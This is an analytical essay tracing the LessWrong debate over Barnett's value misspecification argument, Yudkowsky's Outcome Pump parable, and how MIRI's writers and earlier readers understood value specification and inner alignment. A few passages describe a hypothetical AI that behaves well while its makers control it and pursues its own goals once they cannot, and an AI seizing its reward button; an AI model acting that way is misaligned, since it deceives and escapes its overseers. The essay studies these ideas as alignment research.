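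Kokotajlo pressed Barnett on whether the agent would end up pursuing whatever the model rates highly, whatever the model would rate highly when working normally, or what is actually good for people. Barnett meant the second. Kokotajlo objected that such an agent might one day read about a harmful text that the model scores highly, and would then produce that text. He also said that the solution Barnett was assuming "sounds like basically the whole alignment problem to me".

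Barnett accepted that much remained to be done, including supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, but he still thought it good news that one part had turned out easier than many had imagined. Another commenter, Martin Randall, agreed with him about the history but suggested that it changed little. Randall wrote that the remaining problems were enough to kill everyone about 42.5 times, because Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster has 43 items and Barnett's post addresses part of one.

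### Yudkowsky on prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied under the post that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict something as simple as what a human will give a thumbs-up to. He said that anyone whose close reading of his essays led them to conclude otherwise had "arrived at a contradiction" and needed to start again.

He then explained what he thought Barnett had missed. In Barnett's version, as Yudkowsky understood it, a machine will struggle to work out what people wish for because wishes are complex. Yudkowsky said his point was that, because wishes are complex, people must get something large into the machine's preferences. Getting anything into its preferences is already unreliable, he wrote, and getting something large in is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit of information. Better prediction does help,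 but only in the way that smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might belong in the finished machine, but progress on them shouldn't make anyone more hopeful about building it.

This answers people who think that GPT-4's good predictions solve alignment. It doesn't quite answer Barnett, because Yudkowsky distinguishes only between human values being in the machine's predictions and being in its preferences. Barnett was talking about a function available to people, which they could read, check and build into other systems. One reader suggested that Yudkowsky had treated this as the same thing as ordinary understanding and was saying that neither was the really hard part. The same reader summarized Barnett's view as being that a very short program can now refer to human values by calling GPT and asking what's good. Barnett called this summary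 reasonably accurate.

Someone on MIRI's side replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks the person who answers what is good is also very short, and nobody thinks it solves any of the alignment problem. Other commenters thought this was a bad analogy. They argued that a person on the phone is slower than a superintelligence and lacks the context of its decisions, while a language model built into the system could share its knowledge and follow its reasoning as it went along.

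Another commenter made the point about complexity more exact by measuring how much extra information it takes to pick out a goal once a machine has a detailed model of the world. A better model makes human values easier to pick out, but it does the same for every other goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that picking out human values takes 300 bits and picking out some rival goal takes 250. If a better model cuts these to 80 and 30, the rival is still 50 bits simpler, and a training process that favours simple goals is no less likely to settle on it. On this account, GPT-4 could understand morality without that changing the odds that training produces a machine with human values.

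Yudkowsky's reply also depends on preferences being much harder to instil than predictions, and several readers asked why they should be. One answer from MIRI's side was that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong goals. The commenter 1a3orn replied that this depends on the training. If half of the examples reward good conduct, training penalises a machine as much for wrong preferences as for factual errors.

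The defence then gave the example of an AI whose makers want it to fill the universe with diamonds, but which really wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamonds is the best way to do that. It will behave exactly like an AI that wants diamonds, so there is nothing for training to correct. The defence also argued that learning half of a goal does not bring the other half with it, whereas general skills tend to develop together. 1a3orn thought that learning half of a goal does lead to the rest, because feedback gets finer as a learner improves. For example, a machine that has learned never to lie would next lose marks for telling Nazis the truth. Quotations from 2007 can't settle this disagreement because it is about how training works.

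Some readers questioned the claim that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences without having any. Vojta Kovarik thought that Barnett's post misrepresented MIRI and strongly agreed that "it was never about getting the AI to predict human preferences", but also said that the language models of 2023 *did* care about our preferences. Kovarik saw the difficulty as getting powerful AIs to care robustly, even under pressure and in new situations.

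Yudkowsky admitted that neither he nor anyone else had expected GPT-4, because the path a technology takes is harder to predict than where it ends up. He and his colleagues had therefore not worded their old explanations to be hard to misread once it existed. He was sure they would have said that a superintelligence could predict human text, had anyone asked, and he wished someone had archived the old conversations so he could search them for proof. This helps explain why the essays lack the disclaimer he now wants them to have, and it means that readers who didn't find the distinction there were not being careless.

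Barnett answered that he had never claimed MIRI thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to understand humans, and quoted the lines in his post where he had said he was not claiming this. His best guess was that Yudkowsky was replying to a "stock character" made up of everyone who had given him bad arguments before. Barnett offered to correct any misreadings Yudkowsky could point to, but he didn't address the argument that complexity makes the problem of preferences worse.

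### Soares checks his own abstract

Soares also thought that Barnett had misunderstood his past arguments, though he couldn't say exactly how. He looked back at the abstract of his value learning paper, where he had written that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He took this as a sign that hindsight wasn't distorting his memory of never having used "value learning" for the problem of getting an AI to understand human values. He added that he hadn't chosen the term and probably wouldn't have.

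The abstract shows that Soares separated understanding from acting years before GPT-4. But Barnett accepted this. The sentence he had quoted from the same paper was about a different task, getting preferences out of a model of a human. Barnett pointed out that he had explicitly distanced himself from the claim Soares was rebutting, and Soares apologised for making him repeat himself.

Soares also remembered a conversation from late 2021 or early 2022 in which people from OpenAI, or perhaps Anthropic, suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions. He had predicted that the models would find these no harder than other questions, so GPT-4's answers hadn't surprised him. Randall replied that GPT-3 had come out in 2020 and that Soares had already changed his mind by the time of the conversation. The prediction counts against the idea that GPT-4 should have changed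 his mind, but it isn't evidence of what he expected in 2015.

Of the three, Soares made the most visible effort to work out what Barnett was saying. He imagined asking an AI what to do if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. His first attempt to restate Barnett's argument using this example ended up as the claim that Barnett had disowned. His second was that human values had proved easier to extract from human data than he once thought, and so are more like the concept of diamond and less like random noise. Barnett said this version came closest to what he meant.

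Soares's answer to that version is the strongest reply to Barnett in the thread. He said that the future would not be nice if a powerful machine pushed the world as far as it could toward GPT-4's "moral-ish" concept. In his view, what people would want in the long run depends on how they reflect and settle inner conflicts, rather than being stored in their heads as one neat idea like "tree". A superintelligence could learn all this, but someone would still have to pick the right target from its many concepts, and he called doing that directly "an implausibly hard task". He agreed with Barnett that specification is hard, but disagreed that a function as good as an ordinary person's judgement would be enough.

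Barnett asked whether ordinary people can identify anything that is safe to optimise for. "Nope!" Soares wrote, at least not directly or in a form that would suit a superintelligent optimiser. He thought careful people could do it indirectly, for example by designing a procedure to work out what humanity would want. Barnett had asked him to name something of this kind that humans can do but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that one of the coming models, if trained only on text from before 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not invent such a procedure. He admitted that this tested the ability only loosely. Very few people have invented such a procedure either, so it seems to test originality more than moral judgement.

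He also roughly estimated that being able to aim a machine at a chosen target was at least 80% of the problem. Barnett's post had caricatured MIRI's position as 99% aiming and 1% choosing the right values. If specifying the target makes up as much as a fifth of the problem, it was never trivial, and it is hard to maintain that getting a machine to care was the only difficulty. But even if GPT-4 had solved specification completely, at least 80% of the problem would remain by the same estimate.

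### Bensinger's quotations

Bensinger, who states on his profile that he speaks for himself and not necessarily for MIRI, gave a good reason for writing at length. He said that if readers suspected Yudkowsky and Soares of revising history, hearing them insist again on what they used to believe would persuade nobody. He thought it would be better to go through Barnett's quotations one by one and set dated examples of MIRI saying the opposite beside them.

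One of Bensinger's examples was MIRI's 2014 research agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a system able to figure out its intended goals is not enough. Barnett had quoted the 2017 version of the same passage in a footnote, along with the next paragraph, about how implausible it would be to write those goals out in full. The passage supports Bensinger's claim about understanding, and the paragraph after it supports Barnett's claim about specification.

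Bensinger also said that the argument that alignment is easy because AI is good with language works against MIRI only if MIRI once believed that alignment looked hard largely because AI was bad with language. If Yudkowsky or Soares had believed this at any time in the past twenty years, he said, it should be easy to find them saying so. He granted that the Outcome Pump of the 2007 parable can't understand language, but denied that the parable's argument depended on this, because a pump that could hold a good conversation would still need the right content in its goals. One commenter objected that GPT-4 is not a superintelligence, so old quotations about what a superintelligence could do were irrelevant, and that Barnett had never made the argument about language.

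After Barnett restated his claim, Bensinger said he now saw why a readable function differed from an AI that is merely good with language. But he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. Barnett responded with the Arbital page on fully updated deference, which describes a function that takes a physical description of the universe and outputs what people truly value. The page says that for a superintelligence this "probably solves the whole problem", which is hard to reconcile with MIRI having considered the function unimportant.

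Barnett saw two ways to read that page. Either Yudkowsky wanted a function far better than human judgement, which Barnett thought was more than survival requires, or he thought in 2017 that nobody could produce even a function of ordinary human quality. Another commenter, who was trying to explain MIRI's view, answered that Barnett was close but mistaken. The commenter argued that human answers to moral questions are not the same as human values, and that a powerful machine that worked to get approving answers would kill us. People would need to get the right concept inside the machine, in a form that its goals can refer to, which makes specifying and aiming two aspects of one problem.

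This commenter thought MIRI's writers would have accepted that summary in 2016 as readily as in 2023, but added that none of them had ever explained these parts "particularly clearly". Barnett had already said that he was mostly not addressing arguments missing from MIRI's pre-2018 publications. Soares presents specifying and aiming as two jobs in his 2017 talk, so even if the authors always thought of them as one problem, a reader of the talk could hardly have known it.

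Other readers asked why MIRI had spent so much time on the broom and the cauldron. Bensinger said the example was meant to show that even small tasks are unnatural for a machine that maximises, and that no obvious patch makes it easier to aim a machine at such a limited task. He said it had nothing to do with a machine misunderstanding the word "fill". One commenter imagined someone replying that engineers already train AI systems to do low-impact tasks and treat it as ordinary engineering. The commenter guessed that Bensinger would then say this will stop working once machines make plans that people can't supervise.

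Tor Økland Barstad had never thought that the broom misunderstood anything. He was puzzled that MIRI had put so much more weight on finding the right objective than on whether a trained machine would adopt it. Bensinger replied that "in retrospect" they should have been more explicit about inner alignment. He said they had left it out of their introduction to the subject because they didn't need it to illustrate the problem. This was perhaps his most important concession, because it explains why someone who learned the argument from those examples would think mainly about specification. It doesn't show that MIRI thought inner alignment was easy.

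### What does a machine understand before it becomes superintelligent?

A commenter called gallabytes sharpened the charge the critic had made in 2022. Everyone agreed that Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to understand whatever humans understand. But gallabytes wrote that Yudkowsky had "very clearly thought" that machines wouldn't understand human concepts and preferences until they were superintelligent or very nearly so, and that this was a major part of the problem. Instead, machines had come to understand a great deal while still weak.

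Bensinger replied by imagining that someone had gone back to 2008 and convinced Yudkowsky that AI would be good with language many years before superintelligence. He was fairly sure Yudkowsky would not have said that this solved a major part of the problem. He asked gallabytes for concrete ways that good language ability would help people handle a superintelligence that was, say, eight years away.

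gallabytes suggested making systems think out loud in text that people can read, and told Bensinger to spend five minutes by the clock coming up with more. (Developers have since built models that write out their reasoning before they answer.) Bensinger pointed out that MIRI had itself taken an interest in this kind of work through its Visible Thoughts Project, but he saw a difference between opening up a new direction for research and solving a major part of the problem. In his account, MIRI had always thought that the main difficulty was to aim a superintelligence at any specific goal, and that choosing the right goal was a "smaller but nontrivial" further step.

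The charge has two parts, and Bensinger's counterfactual tests only whether Yudkowsky thought early understanding would help much. Nobody can run that test, but Bensinger knew Yudkowsky well and his answer is plausible. Yudkowsky could have thought early understanding wouldn't help much and still have expected understanding to come late, and gallabytes has some support on the timing. In a 2013 essay, Bensinger warned that the seed AI might be too simple to grasp what its programmers meant, and he accepted in this thread that he and Yudkowsky had expected good language ability to come later than it did.

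When someone asked gallabytes for a source, Barnett offered a 2010 exchange in which a commenter wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English" and Yudkowsky replied "Well said." Barnett thought this gave the charge some support and was at least consistent with it. Bensinger, incredulous, wrote that someone can expect little progress in language before superintelligence without thinking that language is a major part of alignment. He added that every off-topic remark Yudkowsky ever made is also consistent with the charge.

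Another reader then quoted the rest of the 2010 comment. Its author had added that the difference was modest in the way that Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush. Sixty years earlier, the author wrote, someone might have believed that a computer would one day play a legal game of chess but not that it would beat several grandmasters at once. Getting from one to the other took only a few decades, and the author doubted that getting from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take as long.

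So the remark was about how quickly AI would progress, not about giving an AI good goals. Barnett's post uses the line more cautiously, in a footnote where he guesses why specification looked so hard. The full comment supports that guess a little, since it puts command of English fairly late in the development of superintelligence. But "less than a few decades" allows a much longer gap than gallabytes's "very slightly before". Chris van Merwijk added that events hadn't refuted the prediction, which would still hold if superintelligence arrived within a few decades of machines that understand English. Barnett retreated to a smaller claim, that if Yudkowsky expected machines to master language very late, this might explain why he wrote about a device that throws your mother out of a burning building.

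### The claim Barnett had disowned

Barnett had by then lost patience, and said that all three MIRI writers had "flagrantly misinterpreted" him as saying that they thought AI wouldn't understand human values, even though he had said more than once in the post that he was not claiming this. He thought this was a worse mistake than his own misreading of one old comment.

The complaint is largely fair. Yudkowsky spent most of his reply on the claim Barnett had disowned. Soares began with that claim before addressing something closer to Barnett's point, and Bensinger grasped the difference only after Barnett explained it again. But other readers had trouble too. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted a draft summary for his newsletter, another commenter told him he had missed the subtler point. Linch, whose summary Barnett recommends at the top of his post, said he hadn't fully understood the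 main idea from the post alone. Barnett had opened with a caricature of people who did hold the disowned view, and he relied on GPT-4's common sense in a way that sounded much like them.

Barnett thought the debate came down to whether MIRI had counted inner alignment as part of "value specification". He found that reading implausible, and at best ambiguous. The Arbital entry's wording can't prove either side's reading, because it defines the task as pinpointing good outcomes *to an agent*, which could mean giving the agent the information or giving it the goal. Bensinger also said he wasn't sure whether the three-sentence entry was about the agent's beliefs or its goals.

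When Barnett restated his case a year later, he left out the readable function. He wrote that many people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected designers to give a general AI a specific goal, perhaps a utility function written in Python or C++, which the AI would then pursue rigidly to its logical extreme. He contrasted this with language models, which usually do what their users mean. The new version is easier to follow and can't be mistaken for the claim he had disowned. But it is about a whole community rather than three writers, and its evidence is how language models behave, whereas the original argument relied mainly on the answers they can give.

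## Do the explanatory notes added later fit the texts they explain?

Yudkowsky signed and dated the note he placed above his wish-granting parable in May 2024, so readers should be able to tell that it isn't part of the original. Another online copy of the essay still opens without the note. He says in the note that the example isn't literally about an AI and that the essay's point is the algorithmic complexity of human values (another name for the Kolmogorov complexity that the essay mentions). He adds that this complexity matters for what a superintelligence would want, not for what it could predict.

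The 2007 wording gives each claim some support, though it supports the last one least. But most of the essay is about how hard it is to write down what you want, and the note leaves that out.

### A device that isn't an AI

The note is correct on a literal reading. The words "artificial intelligence" don't appear in the essay, and Yudkowsky says twice that the Outcome Pump isn't sentient.

The essay is less clear about what the pump stands for. Yudkowsky calls it "a genie of the second class", which puts it in the same scheme as genies that can think. He also mentions more intelligent genies, and compares writing a wish to programming a machine to do arithmetic or play chess. In an early comment under the essay, he warned that a powerful enough pump could wish stronger pumps into existence until the genie became more powerful than its owner, which is also how he expected AI to develop.

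Another argument in the note is that the essay would have used an AI as its main example if it had been about what AIs can't do. This argument is weak because writers of parables routinely use one thing to talk about another.

A reader who reviewed *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* called the note implausible on these grounds. The reader sees the essay as "a glorious parable about AI and genies" and thinks Yudkowsky's later account reduces it to a remark about algorithmic complexity. "Yeah, I deny that, Death of the Author and all," the reader wrote, using a critics' phrase for the view that authors have no special say over what their texts mean. The reader admitted that the review was mostly feelings. One of its complaints is that the new reading is boring, which is no evidence against it. The reader also argued that if so many literate people misread the essays,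 both at the time and later, then the young Yudkowsky must have been a bad writer with bad readers. That argument works only if those people did read the essays in a way that the note rules out.

Yudkowsky gave the best reply to this criticism in another exchange, in the comments under the parable. He agreed that the essay "certainly bears upon AI", but said it does so by making a point about how complex a task is. He used a device with no intelligence to talk about the task itself, apart from any particular machine that might carry it out. This explanation fits the story well. Because the pump has no mind, readers don't have to wonder whether it misunderstood the request or resented its owner, and the disaster can only come from what the owner asked for.

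The person Yudkowsky was answering replied "Yes, and", arguing that the essay is about both the complexity of values and powerful genies, including intelligent ones. Reading a parable well, on this view, means knowing which of its properties carry over. Jesus compared the kingdom of heaven to a pearl, but this doesn't mean that heaven is found inside oysters, and the pump likewise doesn't mean that AIs will be unintelligent. The same person thought that hardly anyone had drawn this "farcical" conclusion, but understood why Yudkowsky wanted a note to rule it out.

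The two nearly agreed by the end. Yudkowsky had written earlier in the thread that the essay is about the complexity of what people need to get inside the AI. So the note is right about the example, but we learn little from this about the essay's subject.

### Complexity and what the note leaves out

The later account's claim about complexity fits the essay best. It matches the title and Yudkowsky's remark in 2007 that this complexity is finite but not small.

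Most of the essay, though, shows somebody trying to state a wish and failing. Yudkowsky tells the owner, "You failed to ask for what you really wanted." The epigraph comes from the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to word wishes so carefully that no genie could abuse them. He imagines how they would word the wish about the burning building, with clauses to rule out an explosion, crumbling walls, and so on. He concludes that the project is futile.

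The complexity of values explains why the owner fails, so it isn't wrong to call it the point, as the note does. But the note mentions only two things that complexity might affect, what a machine predicts and what it wants. The owner's problem is specifying the outcome, which is neither of these. In October 2024 Yudkowsky summarised the essay again, saying it illustrates that "crisp physical predicates", such as the mother's distance from the centre of the building, won't work to say what you want. This summary is about specification, so it fits the 2007 text better than the note does.

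### Wanting and predicting

Yudkowsky's requirement that a safe genie share its owner's values gives the note's last claim some support, because sharing values takes more than predicting them. He also wrote that such a genie would need no instructions and would run its own "should function".

The essay leaves open whether an intelligent genie could work out what its owner wanted. An example of a genie that understands its owner perfectly and ignores what it understands would have made the distinction between understanding and wanting clear, but the essay doesn't include one. The note also says that the point about complexity belongs to "a larger argument", which the essay doesn't set out, so whether complexity bears on wanting depends on other texts.

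One commenter doubted that a pattern's complexity is so separate from the difficulty of learning to predict it. A pattern that a short program can reproduce usually takes few examples to learn, while one that needs a long program takes many. If human values have a long description, they should also be harder to learn to predict. This matters for a weak system with limited data, but hardly for a superintelligence. The note is accurate about superintelligences, but it doesn't cover the weaker machines that people would have to build first.

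The same discussion produced a sharper objection about how the pump goes wrong. A machine that understands its makers but wants something else will behave well while they have power over it, so as not to give itself away. As a commenter put it, such a machine would save your mother exactly as you want for as long as you could control it. Once you couldn't, it would pursue its own plans and not save her at all. It would never rescue her in a horribly literal way, as the pump does, so the story illustrates a bad specification much better than it illustrates a machine with its own desires. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the story illustrates only how much a machine would have to want, not how it would behave if it wanted the wrong thing.

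### The argument in the comments

Barnett replied to the note in October 2024. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had meant it for him, but he repeated that he had never accused MIRI of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He thought complexity mattered to MIRI's case because, if human values are complex, it is hard to make an AI care about them. But if people had a function that rated outcomes reliably, he argued, they would only need to make the AI care about that function, which is simple to refer to even if its contents are complex.

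Barnett backed this up with Arbital's page on the complexity of value. According to the page, making a nice AI is hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify", not because AIs are naturally nasty. This is good evidence for Barnett, since the page predates the dispute and links complexity to the difficulty of specifying what we want.

Yudkowsky answered that the essay's "narrow point" was that even a perfect black box for evaluating outcomes wouldn't change how complex the thing inside the AI has to be. He said such a box might simplify some approaches, but they would still fail because nobody knows how to aim an AI at a chosen goal. He also denied that anyone can connect a function directly to an AI. The function has to take some physical form, he argued, such as a person pressing a reward button, and the AI could take control of that, much as Soares had warned.

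Barnett thought people could avoid this. He argued that checking a machine's work is usually easier than doing it, and that supervisors could use simpler AI tools to help them check. But he mainly objected that Yudkowsky was changing the subject. Barnett had said that "outer alignment", the problem of giving a machine the right objective, looked easier than the essay suggested, and replying that inner alignment is still hard doesn't answer that. He added that Yudkowsky's intentions in 2007 didn't matter much, because he was responding to what was written and couldn't know what Yudkowsky had been thinking.

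Yudkowsky called Barnett's use of the term anachronistic, because someone else had invented the distinction between outer and inner alignment years after the essay, and he had never thought it a clean one. He asked Barnett to separate whether the essay is true from any later ideas for solving the problem it describes. Barnett replied that he was using the term only as a label for a problem that the essay plainly describes. That seems a sufficient defence, since the owner of the pump is certainly trying to state the right objective. Historians also use modern names for diseases when they describe old epidemics, which misleads only if the name adds something that wasn't there.

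Another commenter pointed out that Barnett was already doing what Yudkowsky asked. He had not called the parable false. His 2023 post mentions it only twice, in fairly minor ways, and criticizes MIRI's position in about 2016 and 2017. Barnett agreed, and said he was disputing the role many readers had given the parable in a larger argument about why alignment is hard. Asking critics to judge one step of an argument separately from its conclusion is reasonable, but Barnett had already accepted the step. The note also brought up the larger argument to explain why the step matters.

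Barnett may have conceded too much when he said that the essay has no clear thesis and so can't be wrong in any strong sense. Its claim that there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality is a clear thesis. One commenter thought this claim had proved too strong, because current AI systems respect common-sense limits without sharing the whole of human morality. Yudkowsky could answer that these systems belong in his separate class of genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". Another commenter disliked that separation and wanted a continuum of genies, some safer than others.

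### Two versions of the larger argument

A commenter on Yudkowsky's side set out two candidates for the larger argument. Both start from the claim that people who try to write down what they want by hand will fail, so what they want must be complex. Both also assume that some process will give a powerful AI its values, and that people would like to influence that process.

In the version that relies on chance, nobody knows how to steer the process towards a particular goal. Left alone, the process tends to produce simple goals, so it is very unlikely to produce one as complex as human values. The version that relies on pointing holds that the more complex our values are, the harder they are to point at, and so the more work it takes to make an AI pursue them. The commenter believed that Barnett had attacked only the pointing version.

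The commenter who had defended Barnett answered that the chance version barely needs complexity. Suppose it takes N bits, or yes-or-no choices, to pick out human values, and the process in effect sets each bit at random. There are 2^N ways to set them and only one is right, so

P(human values) = 1 / 2^N.

| Bits needed (N) | Chance of hitting the target |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 128 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million |
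| 100 | about 1 in 10^30 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10^301 |

Seven bits, enough to encode a single typed character, already bring the chance below 1%. Even a crude goal would need far more bits. The commenter noted that a rule mentioning "humans" would have to include a full account of what is and isn't a human. At 100 bits the chance is already negligible, so going to 1,000 makes no practical difference. Human values could be much simpler than Yudkowsky says without changing the conclusion, so this version of the argument doesn't need complexity as a premise.

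It becomes one if people have some control. Suppose they can reliably set *k* of the bits and the rest are random. For goals longer than *k* bits, the chance is then

P = 1 / 2^(N − k).

If *k* is 100 (an invented figure), people can be sure of getting any goal that takes 100 bits. A goal of 110 bits has a chance of 1 in 1,024, and one of 300 bits has almost none. The chance of success therefore depends on the goal's complexity, which fits the essay's emphasis on complexity. The commenter who raised the possibility of partial control suspected that it was really a form of the pointing version. Partial control also makes the argument depend on how much control people have, which experience with real systems can change.

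The first commenter used an example to dispute Barnett's idea that a function makes the target simple. In it, Alice wants to grow meat from cow cells and needs about 500 genetic changes to get a suitable cell. Bob tells her that a new paper contains a program that scores any genome for this purpose, so her target is now very simple because she can just refer to the program. Alice answers that she still can't make the changes. She can use the score to work out what to put in the genome, but the program has no effect on the cells. The target is as complex as before for the process that produces cells, and that is the complexity that matters.

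The analogy shows how a short description can be useless to someone who can't act on it. Another commenter agreed that it applied in 2007, when nobody had any idea how to use an AI's knowledge to direct its behaviour, but said that researchers have since proposed several plausible ways of doing so. Barnett's defender went further and said that people now get machines to compute very complex functions with little trouble, including descriptions of human values that would have looked like "impossible magic" in 2007. The remaining difficulty, if there is one, is to make such a function serve as the AI's values. The commenter who had told the story about Alice replied, "Right, that is the problem."

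The 2007 essay doesn't describe how a machine gets its values, so it can't settle which version is right. The Arbital passage about the work needed to specify niceness favours the pointing version. So does Yudkowsky's 2023 comment that getting something large into a machine's preferences is harder than getting in one bit, since that is true only if people have some control over those preferences. But in 2024 he wrote that nobody can point an AI at anything, which is the premise of the chance version and makes complexity almost irrelevant. The note's claim that complexity matters to the larger argument fits the version Barnett was criticising better than the one his opponents preferred.

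### Barnett's notes on his own post

Barnett also added a line at the top of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, marked "ETA" for "edited to add". In it, he says he is not claiming that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values. This fits the body of the post well, since he says the same there. He has edited the post over time, so its current wording doesn't prove what the first readers saw, but he was already quoting such disclaimers in the comments when Yudkowsky first replied.

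Other passages support the opposite reading. His appeal to GPT-4's common sense resembles the arguments of the critics he caricatures, and a hurried reader could easily mistake him for one of them.

Barnett's restatement, written about a year later, fits the 2023 post less closely. The post does contrast machines that rigidly follow a flawed goal with language models that do what users mean, and Barnett calls this only "one of the main ideas" he wanted to convey. But in 2023 he said the "key" point was that GPT-4 can tell people openly which outcomes are good. In his October 2024 comment under the parable, he again said that his main point was about building a function that rates outcomes. Within about a year of publishing the post, he had given two explanations of it with different emphases.

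The restatement also brings back the old confusion over whether the AI understands its instructions. Barnett writes that in the classic thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips would "misinterpret" the instruction by taking it too literally. He then insists that he isn't talking about whether machines understand English, but misinterpreting an instruction ordinarily means failing to understand it.

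Barnett was open about the changes, however, and said it had been a mistake to frame the original as a reply to MIRI. He also agreed with Seth Herd, who had called the post "important but not well executed", and admitted that the misreading had been predictable. Another commenter suspected that Yudkowsky had heard so many bad arguments that he was too quick to mistake new ones for them, but didn't think the problem was "just Eliezer", having also taken a while to understand Barnett.

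Yudkowsky replied that whichever argument he answered, somebody would say it wasn't the real one. He wished people could bid money on the arguments they most wanted him to answer, and that such a system had existed 24 years earlier so everyone could look back at the arguments listed then.

Barnett had told Yudkowsky that an author's private intentions matter less than the words on the page. By that standard, Barnett's own "ETA" line can't change what his 2023 post meant, but he had already made the same point in the disclaimers in its body. His later restatement drops the point he had called key, and nothing in the body of the post supports that omission, so anyone testing his original argument should use the 2023 wording.

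## How did readers before 2020 understand these texts?

Comments, emails and published criticism from before 2020 show how some readers understood MIRI's writers at the time. These readers are not a random sample, because people who agree with an essay usually don't write about it. The sources can therefore show that an interpretation existed, but not how many people shared it.

### Under the parable

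Some of the first commenters on Yudkowsky's parable thought the problem was specification. One wrote that people would need to formalise human morality first, and that this seemed hopeless. A later comment in the same thread compared formalising morality for a "friendly AI" with formalising the astronomy of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The concern was that human morality might be just as mistaken, and that formalising it would preserve the mistake. Someone replied, accepting this and pointing to Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to rely on what humans would want if they were better informed.

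A commenter called Eric didn't think of AI at first. He objected that engineers adapt a technology to its users at every stage, so nobody would end up with a device as uncontrollable as the pump. He thought the problem would go away if someone could make the pump sense the "proper (implied) parameters" of a request. Yudkowsky replied with his warning about pumps that create stronger pumps, and added that methods that worked while the genie was weaker than its owner would fail once it was stronger. Eric then clicked on Yudkowsky's name, found the institute's website and understood why Yudkowsky had called this unfortunate. Until then, the only AI Eric knew was a website that plays twenty questions. His first reading somewhat supports Yudkowsky's 2024 remark that the example isn't literally about an AI, though other early readers made the connection unprompted.

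Another early commenter doubted that a genie would be safe even if it shared all its owner's values, because human judgement may pick out good things only from the options people normally meet. Tastiness was a fair guide to healthy food until manufacturers could search a much larger range of possible products, and a genie would search a far larger range still. This worry, which Soares also raised in 2023, is much older than GPT-4, but the commenter raised it as a doubt about the essay, which suggests that the essay didn't already contain it.

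People went on replying to these comments for years. In one exchange, probably from around 2015, a commenter suggested wishing for the genie to interpret wishes the way the person making them does, and asked what could go wrong. Another answered that the genie couldn't know how, because you don't form many of your interpretations until somebody puts a strange case to you. It would need a model of you exact enough to answer questions you had never considered. A third commenter thought this mattered less than it seemed. A genie could easily predict that you don't want to live longer as a colony of fungus. It might struggle to tell whether you would prefer 200 years of life with a 20% chance of a painful death or 201 years with a 21% chance, but you wouldn't mind much if it guessed wrong.

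Elsewhere in the thread, one commenter understood the difference between knowing and caring. Somebody had asked about a genie that knows what everyone in the world would do but has no experiences of its own. The commenter replied that this was too little information, because the answer depends on what people have programmed the genie to do with its knowledge.

By 2012, people regularly cited the parable in discussions of AI. A dialogue that July between Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, and Bill Hibbard linked to it. So did a comment that May on a post whose title was a question about whether "a human-level understanding of human wants" is enough.

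### A critic and a supporter in 2011

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) left a fuller record in a phone call and a series of emails that they agreed to publish. Holden Karnofsky worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who supported MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute.

Karnofsky asked why anyone would build an AI that acts on the world when they could build one that only reports, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Tallinn answered that people could easily turn a reporting AI into something dangerous. Someone might attach a simple program that kept asking it which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Even a user who only wanted power might destroy the world by accident, through a programming error or "ambiguity in your questions". Tallinn linked to the parable at this point. Karnofsky already knew the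 parable and thought it applied well to an AI designed to maximise something in the world, but not to one that reports.

Both men therefore read the parable as a lesson about AI, and mainly about specifying what it should do. Tallinn's machine predicts the world extremely well, and the danger comes from what someone asks it for.

Karnofsky then wrote out his machine as a short program:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
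2. Predict the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data.
3. Score each outcome with the utility function.
4. Show the user the action with the highest score.

He described the first step as "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". He said that only prediction had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and asked Tallinn which steps worried him. Tallinn named prediction, and later complained that this step had become a rug under which all the potential problems could be swept.

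The first step is close to the function Barnett described twelve years later. Karnofsky took it for granted and Tallinn did not object, so neither seems to have learned from MIRI that this step was the hard part. But Karnofsky was a critic, and Tallinn said he had limited knowledge of MIRI's research, so their silence is weak evidence of what MIRI's writers thought.

### Karnofsky's criticism and the replies

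In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He had read a very large share of its public arguments, including most of Yudkowsky's main series of essays, so his post is better evidence of how readers understood these texts than most commenters' remarks are.

In his summary, the institute believed that a future AI would probably maximise a utility function and be too powerful to stop. It also believed that the function would be "Unfriendly" unless somebody took great care over it, because what people value is a "tiny subset" of what is possible. He did not say the institute believed that the AI would fail to understand people.

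Karnofsky thought the institute was too hopeful about specification. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if its researchers had a formal argument that their function was safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He thought the function might not capture the programmers' values, or might capture them and prove catastrophic anyway. He added that the machine's model of the world might contain a flaw that emerged only after the machine had greatly changed its surroundings. That would be a failure of knowledge, but he presented it as his own worry, not the institute's.

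Another of his objections resembles an argument people now make about chatbots. As far as he knew, programmers could judge the intelligence of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, only by whether it answered as a well-informed person would. They judged Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was. He wrote that if engineers treat a program as intelligent when it does what seems good to them, friendliness may end up "naturally and subtly baked in". He was more than 90% confident that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would come to look meaningless or unimportant.

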